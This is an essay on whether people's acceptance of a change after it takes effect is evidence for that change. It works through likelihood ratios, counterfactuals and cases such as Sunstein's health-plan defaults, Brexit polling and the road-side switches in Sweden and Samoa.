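# Would people have accepted the opposite? Testing whether acceptance after a change is evidence for it

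## The argument that later acceptance proves nothing

People often oppose a law, a policy or a new way of life and later accept it. Defenders of the change cite this acceptance as evidence that the change was good. Critics reply that people would have accepted the opposite change just as readily, so their acceptance is no evidence for the change that was made. Versions of this reply appear in political philosophy, the economics of default rules and the ethics of parents' decisions for their children.

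The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2017) gives an example in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*. A default rule places a woman called Mary in a Bronze health plan, which costs less than the Silver and Gold plans but covers less and has a higher deductible (the amount a patient pays before the insurer starts to pay). Mary prefers Bronze and has no interest in switching. In a parallel world much like this one, the default rule places her in Gold, and she prefers that plan and has no interest in switching.

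Sunstein was writing about nudges, ways of presenting a choice that steer people without forbidding anything. He and the economist Richard Thaler had proposed that a nudge should leave people better off by their own judgement. Mary's case meets that test in both worlds, and Sunstein concludes that choosing between them requires some direct inquiry into her welfare. He also describes Thomas, a seriously ill man who is unsure about an operation. Thomas's doctor recommends it, emphasizing what he could lose without it, and Thomas agrees. In the parallel world, the doctor advises against it, again emphasizing what he could lose, and Thomas agrees with that advice too.

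If an insurer defended the Bronze default by pointing out how content Mary is, an insurer in the other world could defend the Gold default the same way.

### The premises

Written out in full, the argument runs:

1. People accepted change A after it took effect.
2. Had the opposite change B taken effect instead, they would have accepted B equally.
3. An observation supports one hypothesis over another only if it is more probable under the first.
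4. So people's acceptance of A does not support the view that A is better than B.

Premise 1 is an empirical claim that surveys and records of behaviour can check. Premise 2 is also empirical, but it concerns something that never happened, and in real cases most of the dispute will be about it. To assess it, we apply the symmetry test by asking whether people would have accepted the opposite change as readily as the one that was made. If they would have accepted either, acceptance is two-way. If they would have refused B, acceptance is one-way and the argument fails because premise 2 is false. In Mary's case premise 2 is true because Sunstein wrote the story that way.

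Premise 3 is one half of what statisticians call the law of likelihood, a principle of evidence that some of them reject. Error Statistics' *Why the Law of Likelihood is bankrupt* (2014) discusses an example from the statistician Richard Royall. Someone shuffles a deck, turns over the top card and finds the ace of diamonds. That card was certain to appear if all 52 cards were aces of diamonds, but had one chance in 52 if the deck was normal. By the law of likelihood, the draw therefore favours the trick deck by a factor of 52, and any other card would have favoured a deck made up entirely of that card just as strongly. Royall accepted this result, but his critics object that a higher probability should not be *enough* for support. Their objection doesn't count against Premise 3, which says only that a higher probability is *necessary*.

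But the four lines are not yet a valid argument, because premise 2 compares two changes, while premise 3 compares two hypotheses about the merits of one change. To connect them, we can consider whichever of A and B is in fact worse. By the first two premises, people accept it or would have accepted it, so being worse does not prevent acceptance in this pair. Concluding from this that people would have accepted A even if A had been the worse one requires a further assumption, which can be false.

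Mary's plans show how the premises can all be true and the conclusion false. She sees Gold's drawback, its price, on every bill, but she won't notice Bronze's thin coverage until she falls ill. Suppose Gold is the better plan for her. She might accept either one, as premise 2 requires. Yet if Gold had been a bad bargain, she would probably have noticed and complained, so her contentment with it is some evidence in its favour, contrary to the conclusion. The argument needs the further assumption that people would be about as slow to notice the faults of one change as the faults of the other.

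The argument also works only if B is comparable to A in size, duration and how hard anyone promoted it. And "equally accepted" must cover everything about the acceptance that an observer could use as evidence. If people would have accepted both changes, but one only grudgingly and after ten years of protest, that difference is evidence.

The conclusion is also comparative. Gold and Bronze may both be much better than no insurance, and Mary's contentment might be a reason to think so, even though it cannot be used to rank the two.

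### Different things that go by the name of acceptance

In premise 1, acceptance broadly means a favourable or at least unresisting attitude to a change after it has taken effect. This covers very different states of mind. A driver who pays a new road toll complies with it. If he thinks it unfair but has given up writing to the council, he is resigned to it. If after a year he no longer notices the charge on his bank statement, he has become habituated to it. Endorsement is stronger than these three, because it requires him to judge that the council was right or that the toll is better than the alternative. He may also simply be glad of the toll because he likes the quieter roads.

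Being glad about an outcome is different from endorsing the decision that led to it, though the two are easily confused. In *Transforming Others*, the philosopher Dana Howard (2015) gives the example of a parent who gambles a child's modest college fund on slot machines and quadruples it. The child can be happy with the money and still think the gamble was indefensible. Howard also describes resignation, in which someone accepts an arrangement she considers unjust because she can imagine nothing better or because resisting it would demand too much of her.

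Opinion polls after Britain's 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union show how readers of a survey can mistake one of these for another. In May 2017 the polling company YouGov offered people three answers, recorded in the poll archive What UK Thinks under *Did you support or not support Brexit*. Forty-five per cent supported leaving and wanted the government to ensure it happened. Another 23% had not supported leaving but thought the government had a duty to carry it out after the vote. Twenty-two per cent wanted the government to ignore the result or try to overturn it in a second referendum, and 9% did not know.

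YouGov combined the first two groups and announced a "pro-Brexit electorate" of 68%. IBTimes UK went further with the headline *Brexit now backed by 23% of Remain voters*. It treated belief in a duty as backing, and mistook a share of the whole electorate for a share of Remain voters. Among respondents who had not supported leaving and who gave an opinion, the "duty" group was about half. Alfred Moore, in a commentary on the University of Cambridge's website, objected that most people now accepted Brexit without necessarily believing in it.

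This middle group had hardly grown, although YouGov also wrote of its "rise". An earlier What UK Thinks series, *Should the British government ensure that Britain does leave the EU?*, has the group at 24% in August 2016, weeks after the referendum, and at 25% in March 2017. The group shrank when the wording changed. In September 2017 YouGov replaced the third answer with a milder one, that respondents would like the government to reverse the decision and stay in. What UK Thinks' *Do you support leaving the EU or not* records 27% choosing that answer and only 17% choosing duty. Opinion may also have moved over the summer, but support for leaving was 45%, the same as in May. It looks as if some people had picked "duty" mainly because the alternative on the list sounded worse.

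It is cleaner to ask people separately whether a decision was right and whether they want it reversed. In a poll that YouGov discussed in October 2017, 47% thought Britain had been wrong to vote to leave and 42% thought it had been right, but many of those who thought the vote was wrong did not want it reversed.

YouGov ran these polls before Britain left, so they measure acceptance of the decision rather than of life outside the EU. Still, the 68%, read as endorsement, would have been a poor guide to later opinion. The Centre for European Reform (2026) reports that people in routine occupations now oppose Brexit by 46% to 36%, although manual workers in England's old industrial heartlands had voted heavily for it.

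The 23% who chose the middle answer think that a government must carry out the result of a vote, and they would presumably have thought so if Remain had won. The reason printed in the questionnaire therefore suggests that premise 2 is true for them. The poll doesn't indicate whether it is true for the 45% who wanted to leave.

### Why nobody observes the other branch

Premise 2 is a counterfactual, a statement about what would have happened if something had gone differently. The statistician Paul Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, explains why such statements resist direct checking. The effect of one cause, he points out, is always relative to another cause. He writes Y<sub>t</sub>(u) for the response that a unit u would show under treatment t, and Y<sub>c</sub>(u) for the response that the same unit would show under the alternative c. The effect of t on u is the difference:

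Y<sub>t</sub>(u) − Y<sub>c</sub>(u)

Nobody can observe both terms for the same unit, which Holland calls the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. In his example, a fourth grader spends a year on either a new arithmetic programme or the standard one and then takes a test. Nobody can observe the score she would have got on the other programme.

For the symmetry test, let Y<sub>A</sub> be how much people accept A if A takes effect, and Y<sub>B</sub> how much they accept B if B takes effect. Premise 2 is that Y<sub>A</sub> and Y<sub>B</sub> are equal. Surveys taken after A takes effect can measure only Y<sub>A</sub>.

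Holland argues that even a person who flicks a light switch on and off relies on assumptions when she concludes that she has seen what happens either way, for instance that the room responds in the same way from one minute to the next and that the earlier flick left no trace. The second assumption is hard to believe for changes that people live under, because a country that tries A for ten years and then switches to B carries the habits it formed under A into B. Another approach is to expose some people to one change and others to its alternative, and compare the averages. That can yield an estimate for a population, but never for a particular person.

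In everyday reasoning, people tend to forget the second term. Howard examines the justification "you'll be glad I did it", a relative of the first-person reasoning that *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning* (Harman, 2009) had defended as usually sound. One of Howard's examples, from a story by the journalist A. J. Liebling, is an old circus clown who blessed his father on television for breaking the clown's legs in childhood so that he would walk comically. The father could have predicted that gratitude, but Howard thinks it obvious that the prediction would not have justified him. According to Howard, the mistake is to consider the attitudes that follow from one course of action while ignoring those that would have followed from the others.

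### Why people might accept either change

Two habits of mind make premise 2 plausible in many cases. One is status quo bias, a preference for an arrangement because it is the existing one. *Nudging for Equality Values in Libertarian Paternalism* (2014) illustrates it with retirement savings. A larger share of staff end up in a plan when their employer enrols them automatically and lets them leave than when they have to sign up, although the financial incentives are the same. However, enrolment figures only record behaviour, and an employee who stays in may like the plan or may never have opened the letter about it.

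Rationalization is finding merits in an outcome because it has happened or will happen. The political theorist Jon Elster described a similar process, which he called adaptive preferences. In Howard's summary, a person whose options shrink comes to want one of those that remain, without noticing the adjustment. The clown may truly love clowning, or he may have talked himself into it because his legs left him few other options. Status quo bias can work without giving people reasons to favor a change, but rationalization supplies them, so a person who has rationalized a change will give a pollster reasons for it and look just like someone who endorses it on reflection.

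Either habit can make people content with whatever happens to be in place. Neither guarantees *equal* acceptance, since some outcomes are much harder to like than others. The contentment also need not last. In *Better off, as judged by themselves*, a reply to Sunstein, the economist Robert Sugden (2017) imagines Thomas reading a medical website shortly before his operation. The site presents the case the opposite way from his doctor, and Thomas now wishes he had chosen differently. So premise 2 is incomplete until it specifies when people are to give their verdict and what they will have heard by then.

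### When the change alters the standard

A commuter can judge a new train timetable by whether it gets her to work sooner, a standard the timetable did not change. A change in values, however, changes the standard itself. Another of Sunstein's characters, Jonathan, enjoys talking on his phone while he drives until vivid warnings make him stop. He is glad, and cannot imagine why anyone would do such a thing. The warnings changed the preferences he now uses to judge them. Most people will side with the later Jonathan because phoning while driving is dangerous, which does not depend on his approval.

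Without that outside reason, the difficulty is plain in a case from the philosopher John Rawls, which Howard discusses. A psychiatrist uses shock therapy to replace a patient's philosophical belief with a different one, and the patient later endorses both the new belief and the treatment. Rawls thought her endorsement irrelevant to whether the treatment was justified. Howard thinks Rawls dismisses it too quickly. If the therapy simply implanted her approval, that approval does not help justify the treatment. But she may have developed values over time for which she can give independent reasons, and every value anyone holds has some causal history.

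Howard's reply is a better defence of the patient's reasons than of her approval. If the psychiatrist had induced the opposite belief, she might have grown into that one too and argued for it with equal conviction. Since she would approve in either case, an outsider who wants to know which belief is right has to examine the reasons. Sugden similarly argues that we can't use Thomas's judgement to decide which context he should choose in, because his judgement varies with the context.

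Political philosophers know a narrower rule of this kind, Bernard Williams's principle that people's acceptance of a justification for power does not count if that same coercive power produced it. In *Political Realism and Epistemic Constraints*, Aytac (2022) argues that this principle excludes too much, since people may accept a state's account of itself for reasons of social identity, without anyone dominating them. The symmetry argument does not depend on coercion, so it applies to Mary, whom nobody coerced. Nor does it require anyone to have designed the influence. John Stuart Mill wrote in *On Liberty* (1859) that the influences that make a man an Anglican in London would have made him a Buddhist or a Confucian in Beijing, and that "mere accident" decides which of these worlds he trusts.

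A person can accept all four lines of the argument and still think that A was an excellent change. Amia Srinivasan, in *The Archimedean Urge*, gives the standard warning that it is a genetic fallacy to infer that a belief or practice is false or unjustified because its origin was contingent. Gold may well be the right plan for Mary, and her readiness to like whatever she has does not count against it. That readiness also does not make Gold and Bronze equally good, or her liking for either insincere. Her medical bills over the next ten years could still show which plan served her better.

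## Calculating what acceptance is worth as evidence

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly an observation supports a hypothesis. It is the probability of the observation if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. For a medical test, the ratio for a positive result is the share of sick people who test positive divided by the share of healthy people who do. Royall's factor of 52 for the trick deck was also a likelihood ratio, but it compared two particular hypotheses. When the ratio is 1, the observation is equally probable whether the hypothesis is true or false, so it supports neither side.

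Bayes' rule uses the ratio to update a probability, and it is simplest in terms of odds. The odds of a hypothesis are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a horse with a 7/12 chance of winning has odds of 7 to 5. The rule is:

odds after the observation = odds before the observation × likelihood ratio

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) uses an example from American mortality figures. About 2.4 million of the 275 million Americans alive at the start of 2000 died that year, so a person picked at random had a 0.87% chance of dying. Learning that the person was 75 or older raises the probability that they died to 8.2%, because 57% of those who died were that old, compared with 5.6% of those who survived, a ratio of about 10. Even with evidence this strong, the hypothesis that the person died remains improbable because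 it was so improbable to begin with.

### When the two changes are interchangeable

Suppose that either A or B is better and we have no idea which. Whichever it is, people accept the better change with probability 0.9 if it takes effect and the worse one with probability 0.7. Suppose also that the two acceptances are independent once we know which change is better, so people's response to A gives no further clue to how they would respond to B.

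A takes effect and people accept it. The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.7, or 1.29, so the probability that A is better rises from 50% to 56%. Then we somehow find out what people would have done with B.

| What people would do | Probability if A is better | Probability if B is better | Likelihood ratio | Probability that A is better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept A (B unknown) | 0.9 | 0.7 | 1.29 | 56% |
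| Accept A and accept B | 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 | 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 | 1 | 50% |
| Accept A and refuse B | 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 | 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07 | 3.86 | 79% |

Two-way acceptance returns us to even odds, as expected from the symmetry argument. Learning that people accepted A had raised the probability by only six percentage points, because people who accept most things give weak evidence when they accept A. One-way acceptance is far stronger evidence.

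The 56% already allows for the possibility that people would have accepted B too. Given that they accepted A, the chance of that is nearly four in five, and 56% is the average of the other two results weighted by their probabilities. So pointing out that people might have accepted the opposite doesn't weaken the evidence. To weaken it, a critic would need to give a reason to think that possibility is more probable than we assumed.

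The return to 50% does not depend on the particular numbers. If we swap the labels A and B, the case in which A is better becomes the case in which B is better, but "people would accept both" stays the same. So if only their labels distinguish the two changes, that observation must be equally probable in both cases, and its ratio must be 1. This argument doesn't apply to "people would accept A and refuse B", because swapping the labels turns it into "people would accept B and refuse A".

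The return to 50% also doesn't depend on the two responses being independent. Trust in the government might make people who would accept A more likely to accept B as well. If this raises the probability of accepting both from 0.63 to 0.68, it does so whichever change is better, and the ratio is still 1. But one-way acceptance becomes much stronger evidence. The probability of accepting A and refusing B falls to 0.22 if A is better and to 0.02 if B is better, so the ratio rises from about 4 to 11. Anyone calculating what one-way acceptance is worth therefore has to know how closely the two responses are correlated, which a critic relying on two-way acceptance can ignore.

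If people would have accepted either change, their acceptance doesn't alter the odds that the one made was better, even if those odds didn't start at 50-50. Suppose a legislature picks the better of two changes 70% of the time. If all we know is that it picked A, A is 70% likely to be better. Learning that people accepted A leaves that probability at 70% if they would have accepted the other change too.

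These calculations also leave out the possibility that neither change is better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* cautions that we can usually weigh evidence only among the hypotheses someone has thought of. We can add a third hypothesis, that A and B are equally good and people would accept each with probability 0.9. If all three hypotheses start at one in three, two-way acceptance raises "equally good" to 39% and lowers "A is better" and "B is better" to 30% each. A and B are still equally likely to be the better change, but there is now some evidence that the choice between them matters less than either side supposed.

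### When one change hides its faults better

Mary would notice Gold's faults sooner than Bronze's, so the two health plans are not interchangeable. Let A be Gold and B be Bronze. Suppose she accepts Gold with probability 0.9 if it is the better plan for her and 0.4 if it is worse. Suppose also that she accepts Bronze with probability 0.95 if it is better and 0.9 if it is worse.

If Gold is better, the probability that she would accept both plans is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If Bronze is better, it is 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.38. Starting from even odds, her acceptance of Gold makes it 69% probable that Gold is better. Learning that she would also have accepted Bronze lowers this only to 68%, because she is almost as likely to accept Bronze when it is worse as when it is better.

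If the default rule had put her in Bronze, her contentment with it would have a ratio of 0.95/0.9, making Bronze 51% likely to be the better plan. Learning that she would have been content with Gold too would lower that figure to 32%, not to the 50% that a critic using the symmetry argument would expect. Two-way acceptance is here evidence against the plan she has, because her acceptance of Gold would be much stronger evidence for Gold than her acceptance of Bronze is for Bronze.

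So "people would also have accepted B" is too weak to support the argument. People must accept B as readily as A when each is the better change, and also when each is the worse one. Equal acceptance rates overall don't guarantee this. Suppose people accept A with probability 0.9 if it is better and 0.5 if it is worse, and accept B with probability 0.75 if it is better and 0.65 if it is worse. If A and B are equally likely to be better, each has a 70% chance of being accepted. But the probability that people would accept either change is 0.585 if A is better and 0.375 if B is better, so learning that they would makes A 61% likely to be better. A researcher who found identical approval rates for two opposite policies would still have to check whether people were equally good at noticing when each policy went wrong.

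All these probabilities are invented, and some statisticians would object to using them at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Likelihood Ratios, Likelihoodism, and the Law of Likelihood* describes a school that would report only objective likelihood ratios, which require each hypothesis to entail the observation or give it a precise probability. "Gold is better for Mary" does neither, so this school would not report a ratio for it. Error Statistics notes that Royall also generally kept to hypotheses that met this standard of precision.

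Bayesians are less strict and may need only rough limits on a ratio. If Mary's insurer knows only that the ratio is between 1 and 1.5, her acceptance moves a 50% probability to between 50% and 60%. That result is vague, but it rules out treating her acceptance as proof.

Under the law of likelihood, the absolute size of the probabilities is also irrelevant. Suppose people had fought a change so bitterly that they had only a 9% chance of later accepting it if it was the better option, and a 7% chance if it was the worse one. Their acceptance would be very surprising, but the likelihood ratio would be 1.29, the same as for the easy-going population with a 90% chance of accepting a better change and a 70% chance of accepting a worse one. Defenders of a change often stress how much opposition it overcame. That history strengthens their case only if people would have been even less likely to accept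 a bad change.

### Better than B, better than before, or merely tolerable

So far the hypothesis has been that A is better than B. Defenders of a change often mean that A is better than what it replaced, and sometimes only that people can live with A. Two-way acceptance affects these three claims differently.

We start with "better than before", so a change is good if it improves on the old state and bad if it makes things worse. Suppose a discriminating population accepts 90% of good changes and 20% of bad ones, while an adaptable population accepts 95% of both. We consider the two kinds of population equally likely. The probability that people accept A is then 0.925 if A is good (the average of 0.9 and 0.95) and 0.575 if A is bad (the average of 0.2 and 0.95). Acceptance is therefore 1.61 times as likely if A is good, which raises the probability that A is good from 50% to 62%.

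News about B now matters because it is evidence about what kind of people these are.

| What we learn about B | Ratio of A's acceptance for "A is good" | Probability that A is good |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.61 | 62% |
| People would accept it, and it is plainly good | 1.58 | 61% |
| People would accept it, and it is as likely to be good as bad | 1.38 | 58% |
| People would accept it, and it is plainly bad | 1.15 | 53% |
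| People would refuse it, and it is plainly bad | 3.70 | 79% |

An adaptable population is almost five times as likely as a discriminating one to accept a plainly bad B. Learning that people would accept it therefore raises the chance that they are adaptable from 50% to 83%. With the updated weights, the probability that they accept A is 0.94 if A is good and 0.82 if A is bad, so the ratio falls to 1.15. If B is plainly good, both kinds of population would probably accept it, so we learn almost nothing about which kind we have.

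When B is as likely to be good as bad, nothing distinguishes it from A, so after people accept both, each is equally likely to be the better one. But the two acceptances still leave a 58% chance that A is better than what came before it, and the same chance that B would have been. Someone defending A can therefore keep some of the evidence by giving up the claim that A is better than B. How much they keep depends on how likely people are to be adaptable. If we were certain that people were adaptable, the ratio would be 1 and no evidence would be left.

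Learning that people would also have accepted the opposite can even strengthen the evidence that A is tolerable. Suppose both kinds of population accept intolerable changes only 5% of the time, and a tolerable change is as likely to be good as bad. Acceptance of A then has a likelihood ratio of 15 in favor of "A is tolerable". After we learn that people would also accept a plainly bad but tolerable B, the ratio rises to 17.6. Adaptable people accept nearly everything they can live with, so their acceptance is weak evidence that a change is good but fairly strong evidence that it is tolerable.

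This assumes a limit to what adaptable people accept. If they would accept an intolerable change half the time, the ratio starts at 2.7 and falls to 2.1. That is plausible, because someone resigned to an unjust arrangement, like the person Howard describes, might resign herself to a worse one too.

Acceptance by millions of people can still be weak evidence that A is good, though a defender might argue that millions of weak pieces of evidence add up to a strong one. Likelihood ratios do multiply when observations are independent. Suppose the percentages for discriminating and adaptable populations now apply to each person separately, so that one person's acceptance has a ratio of 1.61 for "A is good". Ten independent acceptances would have a combined ratio of 1.61 to the tenth power, or about 116. But the ten people belong to the same population, and when we don't know what kind it is, the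 correct ratio for ten acceptances out of ten is 1.58, slightly lower than the ratio for one person. Unanimity would be almost impossible if the population were discriminating and A were bad, but it is quite likely in an adaptable population whatever A is like.

### If A were bad, or if B had taken effect

"They would have accepted anything" can mean that people would have accepted A even if A were bad, or that they would have accepted B if B had taken effect. The symmetry test addresses the second claim, but the likelihood ratio for "A is good" depends on the first, because its denominator is the probability that people would accept A if A were bad.

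Robert Nozick (1988), in *Knowledge and Scepticism*, abridged from his 1981 book, proposes that a person knows something only if she would not believe it if it were false. Philosophers of knowledge came to call this requirement sensitivity, and Becker and Black, in *The resilience of sensitivity*, point to earlier versions by Fred Dretske and Alvin Goldman. The question about a bad A is therefore whether people's belief that A is good is sensitive, meaning that they would not hold it if A were bad.

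To apply the condition, we consider what would actually be the case if the belief were false, and ignore remoter possibilities. Nozick discusses a driver who sees a barn in a field. If the region is full of papier-mâché imitations, the driver doesn't know that it is a barn, because he might well have been looking at an imitation and believed the same thing. If the imitations are all in another country, they don't matter. If Mary's Gold plan were bad, it would probably be because it cost too much, and she would notice that. If Bronze were bad, it would probably be because it covered too little, which she wouldn't notice. Her approval of Gold is therefore fairly sensitive and her approval of Bronze hardly sensitive at all, even though she would accept either.

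The philosopher Sherrilyn Roush expresses a similar idea in probabilities in *Knowledge, Evidence, and Naked Statistics*. One of her examples is a good model of an adaptable population. In a factory where one widget in a thousand is defective, an inspector called Smith approves every widget without looking at it. A colleague doesn't know how rare defects are, so she starts from even odds, but she uses a detector that is wrong once in a thousand times, whether the widget is sound or defective. After approving a widget, either of them can be 99.9% confident that it is sound. But Smith could have been that confident before the widget reached him, and he was certain to approve it whether or not it was sound. His approval therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1, while his colleague's has a ratio of 999.

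All of Smith's success comes from the factory. Similarly, people who would accept any law might live under excellent laws and be right to approve of nearly all of them, but an observer would still learn nothing about a particular law from their approval of it. However, accepting both A and B doesn't by itself show that people's judgement is insensitive, because discriminating people will accept both if both are good. Smith's colleague would approve two sound widgets in a row, and that wouldn't show that she approves everything.

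A belief can also be sensitive even if its opposite would have been just as easy to produce. Nozick imagines a man floating in a tank while operators stimulate his brain to make him believe he is in a tank. If he weren't in it, he would not believe that he was, so his belief is sensitive. Nozick nonetheless denies that the man *knows* where he is, so he adds a further condition, that the person would believe the thing if it were true. The man fails it because the operators could just as easily have made him believe, while he was in the tank, that he was not. A promoter who can produce acceptance at will puts people in a similar position.

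Nozick applies the same condition to a case from the philosopher Gilbert Harman. Newspapers correctly report that a dictator has been killed and then falsely deny it. One person misses the denials and goes on believing the truth, but Nozick is reluctant to call this knowledge, because the denials would have changed that person's mind. Acceptance of a policy can be fragile in this way too. Sugden's Thomas was content with his operation until he read the website.

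People can know more about a change than an observer can learn from their acceptance of it. Suppose Mary reads her bills carefully and correctly concludes that Gold suits her. Had Gold been bad, the bills would have shown it, but status quo bias would have kept her content anyway. Gold's merits caused her contentment, but the bias was what Nozick calls a back-up cause, so the simple condition fails. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge* gives a version of Nozick's condition that takes into account how a person forms a belief. Mary passes that version, because if Gold were bad she would not have come to approve of it by reading her bills. She may therefore know that Gold is good for her. The insurer sees only that she stays in the plan, and because she would have stayed either way, he can't learn from this whether Gold is good for her.

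This difference matters when people are accused of thinking A is good only because they grew up with it. The philosopher Roger White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, starts with a belief whose cause is also a good reason for it. He believes that Tom's baby is a boy because he remembers that the baby's name is Owen. If he had remembered the name Olivia instead, he would presumably have believed that Tom had a girl. This doesn't count against his belief, because babies' names vary with their sex. The fact that someone would have believed the opposite is damaging only if whatever would have changed their mind has no connection with the truth. An insurer's choice of default may well have no connection with which plan is better for Mary.

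Philosophers disagree about how much such accusations undermine beliefs in general. White doubts that a belief's causal history does much to undermine it by itself. Vavova argues in *Irrelevant Influences* that learning of an irrelevant influence on one's beliefs only sometimes undermines them. Both ask whether the believer should change her mind. If Mary learns that she would have liked Bronze just as much, she can go back to her bills and check whether they support her view, but an observer who has never seen the bills can't.

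No one can make A bad, keep everything else the same, and see whether people still accept it. Finding out how people would respond to B is a substitute for that experiment, and it works best when B is a bad change whose faults are about as easy to notice as A's would be. A critic who wants to show that acceptance of A is no sign that A is good should look for a B like that. Showing that people would also have accepted some other good change would barely weaken the defender's evidence, as the ratio of 1.58 illustrates.

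## Deciding what counts as the opposite change

Suppose a town cuts the speed limit on residential streets from 30 miles an hour to 20, and two years later most residents accept the new limit. A critic says they would have accepted the opposite just as readily. The opposite could be at least five different things, and residents might accept some and refuse others.

The critic could mean leaving the limit at 30, which residents had put up with for decades and presumably would have continued to. But nobody would have had to adjust to anything new. By that standard, nearly every reform has two-way acceptance, because people had usually been living with whatever came before it.

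A defender who treats repeal as the opposite change may be mistaking status quo bias for a judgement on the merits, because repeal starts from a town that has got used to 20. The defender could reply that parents now let their children cycle to school and that residents would protest against restoring the 30 limit. But if the council had raised the limit to 40 instead, commuters might have got used to their shorter journeys and protested against repealing the increase.

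Moving the same distance the other way seems fairer, since both changes then start from 30. But the distance depends on the scale. In miles an hour, the opposite of 20 is 40. Drivers may care more about time. A mile takes two minutes at 30 and three at 20, so the new limit adds a minute to each mile, and the council would have to raise the limit to 60 to save them a minute instead. Pedestrians may care more about the energy of a collision, which rises with the square of the speed, and on that scale the opposite is about 37.

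Two changes can also have opposite effects on one measure and the same effect on another. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) gives the example of raising or lowering the intelligence of someone whose welfare is average for their society. Either change makes the society less equal, because it moves that person's welfare away from the average.

The critic might instead mean a rival proposal, such as speed humps. If residents would have accepted those too, their acceptance of the 20 limit doesn't help show that the council chose the better plan. But humps and lower limits both slow cars, so residents who would accept either might still refuse a change that sped cars up.

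Finally, the opposite could be the same change with the winners and losers exchanged. Suppose the 20 limit covers only the north of the town, where two-thirds of the residents live, and drivers from the south lose time. The exchanged version slows the south instead. If all residents accept whatever helps their own street, two-thirds accept the first plan and one-third accept the second. That difference reflects how many people live on each side and is not evidence about whether 20 is a better speed than 30.

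### What has to match

Whichever opposite we choose, we have to imagine it under the same conditions as the actual change. In the table, A is the 20 limit and B is a 40 limit.

| Condition | Example of a mismatch | False conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Size | B raises the limit only to 32, and few people notice | Two-way acceptance |
| Cost | A needs only new signs, but B needs crash barriers and a tax to pay for them | One-way acceptance |
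| Visibility | Signs on every lamp post announce A, but B appears only in the council's minutes | Two-way acceptance |
| Enforcement | Police ignore A, so drivers carry on at 30 and have nothing to object to | One-way acceptance |
| Time elapsed | Pollsters ask about A after five years and about B after two weeks | One-way acceptance |
| Publicity | The council explains A to every household and never explains B | One-way acceptance |
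| Promoter | A popular mayor proposes A, and a haulage company proposes B | One-way acceptance |

A mismatch in the other direction can make acceptance look two-way when it isn't. If the popular mayor had backed B, residents might have accepted a limit that they would have refused from anyone else.

Matching can also go too far. If a 40 limit would kill more children, and residents would refuse it for that reason, their refusal is the kind of evidence the test is meant to find. We should match whatever could move opinion without bearing on the merits, such as publicity or the promoter's popularity, and leave the effects of each change alone. Cost can belong to either group. If the question is which limit is better to live under, we should match the one-off cost of changing over but not a higher yearly cost, which is a fault of B.

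### Left and right

Switching from driving on the left to driving on the right and switching the other way are nearly exact opposites, and countries have done both. Baldwin's *Sweden Changes to Right-Hand Driving* reports that 83% of Swedish voters in a 1955 referendum wanted to keep driving on the left. Parliament nevertheless voted for the switch in 1963, by almost six to one, and traffic moved to the right on 3 September 1967. Nearly two months later, a poll found 57% of the public in favour and 20% opposed. Baldwin, an American highway official, remarked that perhaps this was "only acceptance of the inevitable".

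Samoa switched in the other direction, from right to left. Samoans had driven on the right since 1899, and they learned of the government's plan in September 2007. According to Va‘a (2009), in *Sāmoa*, about 15,000 people marched to parliament that December with a petition of more than 33,000 signatures, in a country of 180,000. Va‘a reports that 18,000 people joined a second march in April 2008, although members of parliament told the New Zealand broadcaster RNZ that only 2,000 or 3,000 had come. Parliament passed the law that month.

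Two weeks before the switch, RNZ (2009) reported that people in the village of Laulii had repainted the new road arrows to point the wrong way. On 8 September 2009, the day after the switch, RNZ Pacific's *Samoa village comes around to road side law change* (2009) described the villagers as "resigned" to driving on the left. A year later, RNZ's correspondent in Samoa said that the accidents opponents predicted had not happened. The governing party also kept power in the 2011 election, according to preliminary results in Pacific Media Watch's *SAMOA* (2011). But Devpolicy's commentary *Samoa’s historic election result* (2021) still gives the road switch as an example of the government's growing control over people's lives.

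So people in both countries complied. In Sweden a majority also came to favour the change, but there seems to be no comparable Samoan poll.

We should expect people to accept a switch in either direction here, because drivers need a shared rule far more than they need a particular one. A Swede who still preferred the left in October 1967 had to keep right to avoid oncoming traffic. Neither Sweden's government nor Samoa's claimed that its new side was better in itself, and both wanted to match their neighbours. The Supreme Court of Samoa (2009), which rejected a challenge to the law ten days before the switch, wondered what would happen if Australia and New Zealand changed sides too. Samoa's main argument for driving on the left would then have become an argument for driving on the right.

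Even this pair has mismatches, most of which made the change harder to accept in Samoa. Most Swedish cars had the steering wheel on the left, which suits driving on the right because the driver can see past the vehicle in front. In Samoa 14,541 of the 18,789 vehicles had it on the left too, so switching to the left side of the road gave most drivers a worse view when overtaking. Sweden spent about $120 million, or $15 a head. The Samoan government expected to spend about $11 a head at the exchange rate Va‘a gives, but opponents' lowest estimate of the total cost to the economy comes to about $1,700 a head. The court contrasted Sweden's four years of publicity with the "distinct paucity of information" in Samoa, and Va‘a suggests that the lack of consultation may have angered people more than the policy itself.

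Both governments changed other traffic rules at the same time. Sweden lowered its speed limits and revised its right-of-way rule. Samoa cut its limits by ten miles an hour, according to Transport Business' *Samoa switches sides*. Fatal accidents in Sweden were well below average in the first two months. Some of the 57% may have been pleased with safer roads that resulted from the lower limits.

The choice of opposite matters even for Sweden's switch to driving on the right. If the opposite is keeping the old rule, Swedes accepted both, since they had accepted driving on the left for decades. If the opposite is repealing the new rule, they probably would not have accepted it. Few would have wanted to spend another $120 million and relearn how to cross the road, and many who had voted for the left in 1955 would have been just as reluctant.

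### Five opposites of a smoking ban

Suppose each pub owner used to decide whether to allow smoking inside. The government then bans it, and five years later most people accept the ban. The responses in this table are guesses, but plausible enough to show the problem.

| Opposite change | Likely response | Acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Go on letting owners decide | People accept it, as they did before | Two-way |
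| Repeal the ban after five years | Many object, having got used to clean air | One-way |
| Require every pub to allow smoking | Non-smokers and many owners object | One-way |
| Require separate smoking rooms | Most people accept it | Two-way |
| Send non-smokers outside whenever someone wants to smoke | Non-smokers object | One-way |

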